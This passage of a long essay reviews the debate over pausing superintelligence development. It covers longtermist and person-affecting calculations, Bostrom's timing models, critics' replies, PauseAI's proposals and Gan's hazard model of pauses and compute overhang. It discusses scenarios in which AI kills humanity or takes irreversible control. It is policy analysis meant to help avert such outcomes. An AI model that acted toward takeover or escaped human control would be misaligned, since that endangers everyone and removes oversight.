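1. Two settled galaxies are twice as good as one.
2. Other people could replace everyone now alive without serious moral loss.
3. A delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation will be.
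4. Value in the distant future counts as much as value today.

Barnett considered the third weak, since human values might drift over a million years just as AI's values might go astray. That is a good objection to waiting 10 million years but a much weaker one to waiting 66. The fourth matters even for short delays. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year would lose nearly half of V by waiting until 2100, well over the 29% limit. Shapira's result holds only if the discount rate is below about 0.5%.

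The second assumption troubles people who worry about the harm of delay. Eight billion people are less than a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ who might live in space. If every potential person counts equally, the deaths of everyone now alive would hardly matter, as long as others replaced them.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, refuses to impose large, concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits that might take billions of years to arrive in full. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay for one point because nearly a billion people would die who might have lived with faster medical progress. In a discussion of his earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025), he calculated a somewhat lower toll of 68 million deaths a year for a decade,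 or 680 million people, 8.3% of the world's population.

Dividing each delay by the risk it removes shows how far apart the two sides are.

| Trade | Years of delay per percentage point | Its author's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett: one year for ten points | 0.1 | Worth it |
| Shapira: 66 years for 20 points | 3.3 | Worth it |
| Gloor: five years for one point | 5 | Worth it |
| Barnett: ten years for one point | 10 | Not worth it |
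| Bostrom: ten million years for one point | 10 million | Worth it |

Shapira's and Gloor's positions both fall between the trade Barnett accepts and the one he rejects. Everyone in the table can defend a pause of a few years without relying on Bostrom's rate.

Pause advocates also accept that a pause would harm people alive today. Gloor calls the preventable deaths during a pause very unfortunate but still thinks a pause is better on balance, and Piper's own grandparents were among those who stood to lose. Extinction would kill living people too, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would save about 80 million of them in expectation, without counting future generations. Models that count only living people compare those lives with the deaths from delay, and they often support a shorter wait than Bostrom's argument does.

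Barnett has two further objections to considering the far future at all. One is that nobody can predict it. Experts on housing policy disagree about the effects of a rule over 20 or 30 years, so he finds it absurd to claim to know effects over billions of years. Charlie Guthmann, in a comment on the 2026 essay, replied that some outcomes are easier to foresee than others. An observer five million years ago could not have predicted human history in detail, but might have guessed that humans would dominate chimpanzees. Guthmann added that Barnett can't claim ignorance of AI's harms while assuming its benefits. Extinction is also unusually predictable in one respect, because its effects don't fade as those of a housing rule do.

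Barnett's other objection is that AIs that killed humanity might build a civilisation of their own and spread through space, whereas an asteroid could end complex life. In that case, the harm from an AI takeover would be limited to the eight billion people alive at the time, and he thinks it should be weighed against the billions whom AI could help. In the 2025 essay, he argued that people who consider the loss astronomical are often just favouring their own species.

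Even then, on Shapira's figures, if delay made either outcome 1% less valuable, hurrying would be better only if an AI takeover were worth at least 95% as much as success. Some AI catastrophes would also leave no successors. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before any AI could survive without human-run power plants.

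Barnett's best answer is that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control, and a delay of centuries is brief on an astronomical scale. The commenter Denkenberger, who also expects humans to lose control eventually, replied that the stakes remain astronomical unless the loss is certain. A one-in-a-billion chance of keeping 10²³ lives is worth 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today. The arithmetic is correct, but a policy based on such a small chance invites the same distrust as Bankman-Fried's repeated bets.

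The case for waiting doesn't depend on numbers like these. Suppose that success would be worth the same to every person, and that a pause until 2100 denied it to everyone now alive, including today's children. With Shapira's probabilities, waiting is still better if future generations together have more than two and a half times as much at stake as the living, so three more generations of the present size would be enough. These assumptions favour building now, because they ignore the ordinary years of life that the living would lose in a catastrophe.

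The trade that Barnett rejects requires future generations to have a larger stake. If a ten-year pause cost 8.3% of living people their share and cut the risk from 5% to 4%, future generations would need about seven times the stake of the living for the pause to be worthwhile. Someone could refuse that trade without being callous about the future, especially if they shared Barnett's view that AI successors would preserve much of its value. But the same person would have a hard time refusing Shapira's trade if a pause really cut the risk by 20 points.

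## Whether people alive today can afford to wait

Most of the reason to wait for decades is to benefit people who don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view, which leaves those people out, and makes the strongest argument against a long wait. In 2003 he defended enormous delays for the sake of future generations, and he still thinks superintelligence might kill everyone.

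### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate and whether a better surgeon is likely to become available. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die each day.

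His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

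(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

This calculation uses the now-or-never formula again, with W at 40 years and B at 1,360. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year today, the limit would be 98.6%.

The 97% limit depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. Under Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan, a 30-year-old would have about 120 more years, and the limit would be 67%. Some readers objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, but a larger one could raise the limit by at most three points.

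### How fast safety has to improve

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Suppose launching AI today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Life expectancy with a launch today is then 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. Waiting a year gives most people another year of ordinary life, but in Bostrom's model each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year and missing the 1,120 years, an expected loss of 28 years. Subtracting the year gained leaves 27 years that a safer launch has to make up. Each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years, so the risk must fall by 27 / 14, or about 1.9 points, for the wait to be worthwhile.

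The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and P the current risk. People should keep waiting as long as the risk falls each year by more than

m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and P = 20%, this comes to 0.0193, the same 1.9 points.

Bostrom reaches the answer by another route in an appendix. He assumes that safety research shrinks the risk at a constant rate r from its starting level p₀, writes down life expectancy as a function of the launch date, and finds the date at which it peaks:

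t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

The two agree. If the risk shrinks at rate r, it falls by rP a year, and setting rP equal to m₀(1 − P) − m₁ gives a stopping point of P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to that level is exactly t*. For example, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes about eight months, which matches Bostrom's table. One entry in the table is wrong, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

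In the model, faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. At a 20% risk, people should wait 2.6 years if research halves the risk every year, but only 1.3 years if it removes 90% of the risk each year, because AI becomes safe enough sooner. If research removes only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting gains too little. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 99% and research removes 1% of it each year, people should wait 35.5 years and then launch, even though the risk of killing everyone is still 69%.

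The rule also shows how far the interests of living people can differ from those of people not yet born. At a 20% risk, a year of delay has to lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, so people who follow the rule would wait about half a year for each point. Shapira's trade of 66 years for 20 points requires a wait more than six times as long per point. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive in 2034 would gain an average of 700 years of life from a launch that year at Shapira's 50% risk, and 220 years from a launch in 2100 at 30%.

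In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considered the same choice for humanity as a whole. The danger of waiting is then that something else destroys civilisation first, which is far less likely in any one year than the death of a given person. If other disasters carried a yearly risk of 0.1%, a 20% risk from AI would have to fall by only about 0.08 percentage points a year to justify waiting. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. Binder therefore worried that spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer, presumably because a selfish developer would launch as soon as the odds were good enough for him.

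### The death rate is too high for short delays

The rule is sound, but Bostrom applies it with a misleading death rate. If one person in 40 died each year, about 200 million people would die in the next twelve months. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the true number is about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. He chose this rate because it gives the right average remaining lifespan, but deaths are concentrated in old age and most people are not old. In his model, 22% of the people now alive would be dead after ten years, while Barnett estimated 8.3% for a ten-year delay.

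This makes a large difference to a short pause. At the present death rate, a 20% risk has to fall by only about half a percentage point a year to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose again that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and that the death rate rises to 1% as today's population ages. People should then wait until the risk is down to 8%, which takes about eight and a half years instead of eight months.

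At a 5% risk, the same rate of research would still not justify waiting, because it lowers the risk by about 0.53 percentage points a year and people alive today would need about 0.65 to benefit from the delay. For very long delays, the model errs the other way, since it has about 14% of today's people still alive after 80 years, which is far too many. So someone who cares only about people alive today has even more reason to refuse a 66-year pause than Bostrom's figures suggest, but could well accept a pause of five or ten years if the risk is substantial and safety research is going well.

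### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

In the basic model, a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much as next year. Bostrom then relaxes this and two other assumptions, adding one change at a time. The table gives a few of his results. The second column shows the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Risk today | Yearly progress | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Life after launch also twice as good | Diminishing returns as well |
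|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | Launch at once | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a benefit the later it comes. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, and the highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never drops from 97% to 44%. So if the risk is 50% with no prospect of improvement, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. Anyone who discounts their own later years at 3% therefore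 can't use the 97% figure, though people don't have to discount those years and many philosophers would call doing so irrational.

A better life after launch raises the risk worth accepting. If each year after launch is worth two of today's, the limit with discounting rises back to 72%. A big enough gap in quality even reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon. But with discounting at 3% and safety improving by 10% a year, no gain in quality, however large, would justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because people could have nearly the same benefit later at better odds.

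The third change allows for diminishing returns, so that an extra decade is worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Drawing on research in health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. This correction is mild, since someone with those preferences would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double the years they have left and, without discounting, a 93% risk to live for 1,400 years.

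Many people would be more cautious. Under the same kind of formula, someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining years would accept at most a 42% risk for a 1,400-year life. Bostrom tests powers between 0.65 and 0.85, which all describe people far more willing to risk death than that person, so it isn't surprising that his results hardly change.

Charles Jones's limits on acceptable risk also depend on how fast extra consumption loses its value. In his model, longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth does, and most people would probably agree that another hundred years of life would be worth more to them than a second car. Bostrom's figures depend on the size of that difference, which is a matter of taste.

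### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks a burst of progress is more likely once AGI exists, because researchers can then probe AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to work on safety problems. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and hope that what they learn carries over. He expects rapid gains for some weeks or months and good progress for perhaps another year, after which the easier problems will have run out.

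He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the point where they could deploy AGI, then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available today, and safety research reduces the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, by 25% a year for the next year, by 5% a year for five years after that, and by 2% a year from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when progress is assumed to slow down. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but no measurements of how long it would last. If the fast stage lasted five years instead of one, the recommended pause could be several years longer.

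In this scenario, developers would pause for 1.3 years, which would cut the risk of the system killing everyone from 20% to about 10%, and then launch it.

If people can also speed up the approach to AGI, it is often best for them to do so. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and safety improves by only 5% a year until then, someone facing a 20% risk should want AGI immediately, followed by a pause of 1.3 years before launch. This would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. At an 80% risk, the launch should come 2.2 years later than it otherwise would.

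Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows the risk but developers can test for it. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Under a good policy, developers launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. In the scenario with AGI available today, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research in the five-year stage goes twice as fast, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases, because developers launch early mainly when the test results are good. Bostrom says the benefit disappears if decision-makers ignore the tests.

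Bostrom and PauseAI both want a pause, but Bostrom would put it at the last stage before deployment, when he thinks a month of research is most valuable. This timing conflicts with PauseAI's proposed treaty.

He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He points out that nobody controls the launch date and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He also leaves out future generations and stranger considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, although he thinks these are important too.

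### Young and old

People alive today have conflicting interests, which an average hides. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so in terms of length of life they lose nothing by waiting another year, even if safety doesn't improve. For someone in their eighties with a 10% chance of dying this year, a 20% risk from launching would have to fall by almost eight percentage points within the year to make the wait worthwhile.

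Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would make the best launch date earlier.

Bostrom considers the view that people have had their fill of life after seventy years or so. On that view, the best launch date would be much later, because the young would have the most to lose and the old little to gain. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people value time that highly when they are ill, they would probably value it more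 with their youth restored.

People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### What living people want

Several critics replied that people alive today care about more than how long they live. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and may want to live in a world they understand. He complained that in the surgery analogy, a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's wishes.

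Bostrom granted much of this. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or claim to endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He said that people's wish for the world to go on would need a separate analysis, which he had planned but set aside because the paper was already so long, and might never do.

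That omission matters because this is where the analogy fails. Ageing kills every patient, but humanity survives because new people are born. A failed launch would kill the patients and end humanity too. The commenter habryka applied the same reasoning to earlier generations, who also faced death and so would have had reason to stake everything on slim chances of immortality. If they had, he thought, humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

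Habryka called the premise sociopathic and said society doesn't decide things on that basis. He argued that governments plan for nuclear waste that will last for centuries, and that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on the comfort of present citizens, and even run up debts for later generations to pay. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

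People plainly care less about future generations than about themselves, but the arguments for a longer pause require only that they care somewhat. To show how little concern is enough, one commenter took Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. The same sacrifice delays the launch by at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's table, and giving up half of life expectancy delays it by at least 28 years.

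This reply is stronger than calling the view sociopathic because it doesn't dispute Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and mortality. People who expect to live for a thousand years can more easily be generous.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader considered a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch would pass the simple test. Almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet a 97% chance of killing everybody seems worse, if anything, because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on.

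Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that the later models take account of more. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The reader replied that the later models still end in a launch at some remaining risk, often a high one, so the same comparison applies to them. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy in the basic model is highest if people launch after about nine years, at a 32% risk. Waiting 45 years would bring the risk down to 5%, but two-thirds of people alive today would have died by then, and average life expectancy would be about 460 years instead of 774. Someone who cares only about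 average lifespan therefore has to launch at 32%. As in the footnote, they would also have to rate the certain death of 32% of humanity as no worse than that risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, doubts that ordinary people want anything like what the models assume. If someone asked them what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than name even 1%. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

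His guess about the answers is probably right, though a first reaction to a strange question is weak evidence of what people would choose after thinking it over. Patients accept dangerous operations when they believe their disease will otherwise kill them. Most people don't think of ageing as a curable disease. If they came to see it that way, they might take more risks, or they might decide that 80 years of life is enough.

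Häggström also blames Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis and leaving the other half for a future that may never come if superintelligence goes wrong. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. On this account, Bostrom suggests that the world should hurry, then retreats to saying that hurrying follows from a view he doesn't necessarily hold. Häggström particularly fears that Amodei will read the paper and feel encouraged.

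The complaint that Bostrom published one half of the argument first is not quite fair, because he had published the impersonal half in 2003, and it helped persuade a generation of researchers to worry about extinction. Replying to critics on LessWrong, he pointed to his earlier papers and said that working out a theory's consequences is normal practice in philosophy.

The complaint about framing is better founded. The paper opens and closes by calling surgery the right analogy, without adding that it is right only if future people don't count. One key sentence also differs between versions. On Bostrom's website it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while on LessWrong this only "becomes plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because so much depends on the death rate, the discount rate and the assumed burst of safety research.

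### Longer lives by other routes

Surgery is worth a large risk only if nothing else can treat the disease. Several readers accused Bostrom of ignoring other ways people alive today might live much longer, such as better medicine for ageing, or cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them.

Bostrom also considers medical progress. One set of results assumes that the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it. With AGI available today and a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it becomes 14.9 years, and at an 80% risk it becomes 33.8. Bostrom says it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years if people became confident, even before the treatments existed, that age-related decline would slow by 90% within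 five years. Most of them could still expect to be alive, and their risk of dying during the wait would be smaller than over ten years at present death rates.

Under the waiting rule, the main loss from waiting is m₀(1 − P), so halving the current death rate, m₀, would roughly halve the safety progress needed to justify waiting another year. If m₀ fell to m₁, the death rate with superintelligence, any safety improvement would justify waiting, because superintelligence would no longer extend people's lives. The only remaining reason to hurry would be a better quality of life.

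But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He models the pace of safety research in eight scenarios, several in great detail, but considers longer life without superintelligence only as a variation on the main results. One commenter considered this the paper's most glaring gap because most of the tables in effect give the possibility no weight. He is right that this biases the results towards haste. Even a modest chance of effective treatments within 20 or 30 years would matter a great deal to people under 50, who could expect to live long enough to use them.

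Bostrom replied in the comments but didn't give a probability. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would lengthen the best delay. He suspects that existing methods of freezing may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Research on ageing has been slow, though he hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible, when the available AI would be most useful to medicine. PauseAI can share this hope and still argue for an earlier pause, because its treaty would pause more general systems while allowing medical AI to continue.

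## Whether a pause would lower the risk

Every calculation in favour of waiting includes a guess about how fast waiting makes superintelligence safer, a rate nobody has measured. Shapira assumed a gain of 20 percentage points over 66 years. Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would remove about one point. At that level of risk, Bostrom's rule for people alive today justifies waiting only if the risk falls by about 1.2 points a year with the death rate he used, or about 0.3 with the actual one. McAleese's guess would therefore justify waiting only with the actual death rate.

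### What the extra time is for

Most advocates want the extra time from a pause for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. In response to people who point to AI's benefits, PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* says that with more time we could learn to develop AI safely.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US hopes a pause could let scientists outside the AI companies catch up. She writes that because peer review is slow, published research generally covers models at least a year old. If companies stopped training ever larger models, independent researchers could study models that stayed the same for a while and reach a consensus that didn't depend on the industry. She still considers it an open question whether alignment is possible at all.

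Governments could use the time too. Scher and colleagues expect that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, world leaders would want years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary researchers could solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that the problem looks solvable in principle, but that researchers can't reliably tell whether they have a solution. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes by failing and trying again, but nobody could try again after a failed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to enhance human intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering. Researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own errors and get alignment right the first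 time. These researchers would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, though Yudkowsky and Soares concede that enhanced people might try to seize power.

*Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone. If he is right, ordinary research during Shapira's 66-year pause would do almost nothing to lower the risk. Building superintelligence safely would depend largely on enhancement or something like it, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the prospects for enhancement very uncertain. Enhanced researchers would also need years or decades to work, so a five-year pause would be far too short. McAleese adds that they might speed up AI development too, but he expects them to help alignment more, because people can build AI by trial and error, while alignment may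 require foresight.

### When a pause would end

PauseAI wants a pause to last until there is a broad consensus that developers have met its two conditions, safety and democratic control. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, published by PauseAI, contrasts this open-ended proposal with the pause of "at least 6 months" in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. PauseAI does not specify what would count as proof or whose agreement would make a consensus.

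Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that would be easier to check. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, but each extra condition would lengthen the pause.

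### How a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some concern politics more than technology. If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't come, people may ignore later warnings. AI companies may become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers. A pause might cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over what already exists. He adds that a failed campaign might still help, because governments might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

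A pause that came too early could seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. PauseAI replies that the danger is already large enough, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to assume the earliest possible date when a deadline is uncertain. A treaty could also take many years to negotiate and bring into force. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models.

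The objection that a pause would be premature is weaker now than when it was made. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, an AI researcher's post on an internet forum, agreed that developers should probably pause if AI approached dangerous levels before safety research was ready. But it said this was a long way off, because language models would never learn to act on their own. No model at the time could download the 3D-graphics program Blender and make a sphere. Models have since become better at completing long tasks and pursuing goals, for instance in software engineering, as Scher and colleagues point out. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even Amodei argued in September 2026, according to Gan, that slowing down can allow time for alignment research and testing. By the post's standard, a pause would no longer be premature, and a treaty that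 took years to negotiate might well come too late.

Pause advocates have a harder time answering the objection that a pause could be badly designed. Bostrom fears rules that load companies with paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, where fewer outsiders would see it. PauseAI expects politicians to weaken its proposal, and concedes that the result could be worse than no pause if, for example, one country stopped and a less careful one took the lead. Its answer is to state its demands clearly and consistently. That won't prevent a bad law, though, so anyone deciding whether to support a pause has to judge the actual bill or treaty.

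A ban could also drive the work underground, so that careful developers stop while reckless ones continue. PauseAI answers that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and that groups without state backing could not secretly gather enough computing power to build AGI until at least ten years after the biggest companies could build it. That estimate looks optimistic if research on algorithms continues. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project with a thousandth of the computing power could match today's leaders in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms too, although they dislike the idea.

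The same trends could create a compute overhang. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted all restrictions at once, developers could jump to far stronger models without learning from the ones in between. Algorithmic progress could matter even more, because a threefold gain each year would compound to about 59,000-fold over a decade.

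PauseAI would also pause relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, though it admits that algorithms are harder to police. It also says nobody should resume training, on any hardware, before knowing how to build safe AI. This answer works if governments end the pause deliberately, but not if the pause collapses because one of them cheats or withdraws. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An overhang would be most dangerous then, because developers would be racing with plenty of computing power and no proof of safety.

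### A pause in Gan's model

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a surprising result about overhang: in some conditions, it lowers the risk. The model has two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of operating the current model, so it adds up for as long as a lab stays at that level. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Safety research reduces both in the same proportion. The total danger per month is

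λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k the step hazard for each unit of added capability, v the speed at which capability grows, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up λ over all the months gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan applies this to a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. It starts with an "Automated Coder", roughly AI that can take over a lab's programming, and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control during this period, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Computing power doubles every six months, whether or not the lab pauses.

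Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start exposes the world to a fairly weak model for an extra year. At a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, this adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.0282, to the cumulative hazard. During the pause, the lab's computing power quadruples, so when development resumes, the lab spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. This subtracts 0.201 from the cumulative hazard. The net reduction is 0.173, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

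A pause removes about the same amount of risk whenever it starts, but staying at one capability level is more dangerous the stronger the model is. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause that starts after month 12.8 therefore raises the overall risk. In that case, steadily slowing capability research so that the 18 months stretch to 30 also raises the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

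These results depend on the assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. If a lab advances twice as fast, the monthly danger from advancing doubles but lasts half as long, so a sudden jump is no more dangerous than a gradual climb to the same level. People who worry about overhang think a sudden jump is more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that faster progress after a pause could add risk if they are right. Advancing accounts for about 0.693 of the scenario's hazard, which is half the total, so a rush that made advancing 25% more dangerous would cancel the whole saving of 0.173.

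The benefit also depends on computing power growing during the pause. Without that growth, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds danger. PauseAI wants to halt hardware progress too, which would reduce both the overhang and any benefit from it.

A pause helps much more if safety research works.

| What happens during a 12-month pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
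| Safety research achieves nothing, but computing power grows | 70% |
| Safety research continues at its usual pace, and computing power stands still | 40% |
| The lab moves its capability-research computing power to safety | 15% |

The 40% used as an input to the model is the AI Futures Project's guess about what a system of independent safety checks could achieve. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and works out that each month of safety research must then remove 8.3% of all later danger. The 15% follows if this guess is right, if lessons from early models fully protect later ones, and if the lab resumes at its original pace instead of racing to catch up. Gan also assumes that labs follow the rules and that the danger ends after the 18 months.

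The same arithmetic works for a lower starting risk, such as the median estimates of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the most effective pause in the table would cut it to about 1.2%, a reduction of nearly nine percentage points for a one-year delay. Barnett, who opposes long delays, would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points. If safety research were that effective, the dispute over a short pause would nearly disappear.

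Bostrom would rather pause late, when researchers have stronger systems to study. Gan finds this better only under certain conditions. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of Gan's scenario, an immediate pause would still be best. If half of the early knowledge also became useless, the best pause would start at month 9.2 and leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one. But the scenario begins with AI that can already automate programming, so it doesn't show whether pausing before that point would be better still.

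The model also shows why PauseAI can't say how long its pause would last. Limiting the risk instead of fixing the date moves the uncertainty from the risk to the date. In Gan's scenario, a limit that delays development by 12 months at the assumed rate of safety progress would delay it by 25 months at half that rate and 52 at a quarter. PauseAI's condition works like a limit on risk, so the pause would be short if safety research went well and could last for decades if it went badly.

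### Other dangers during the wait

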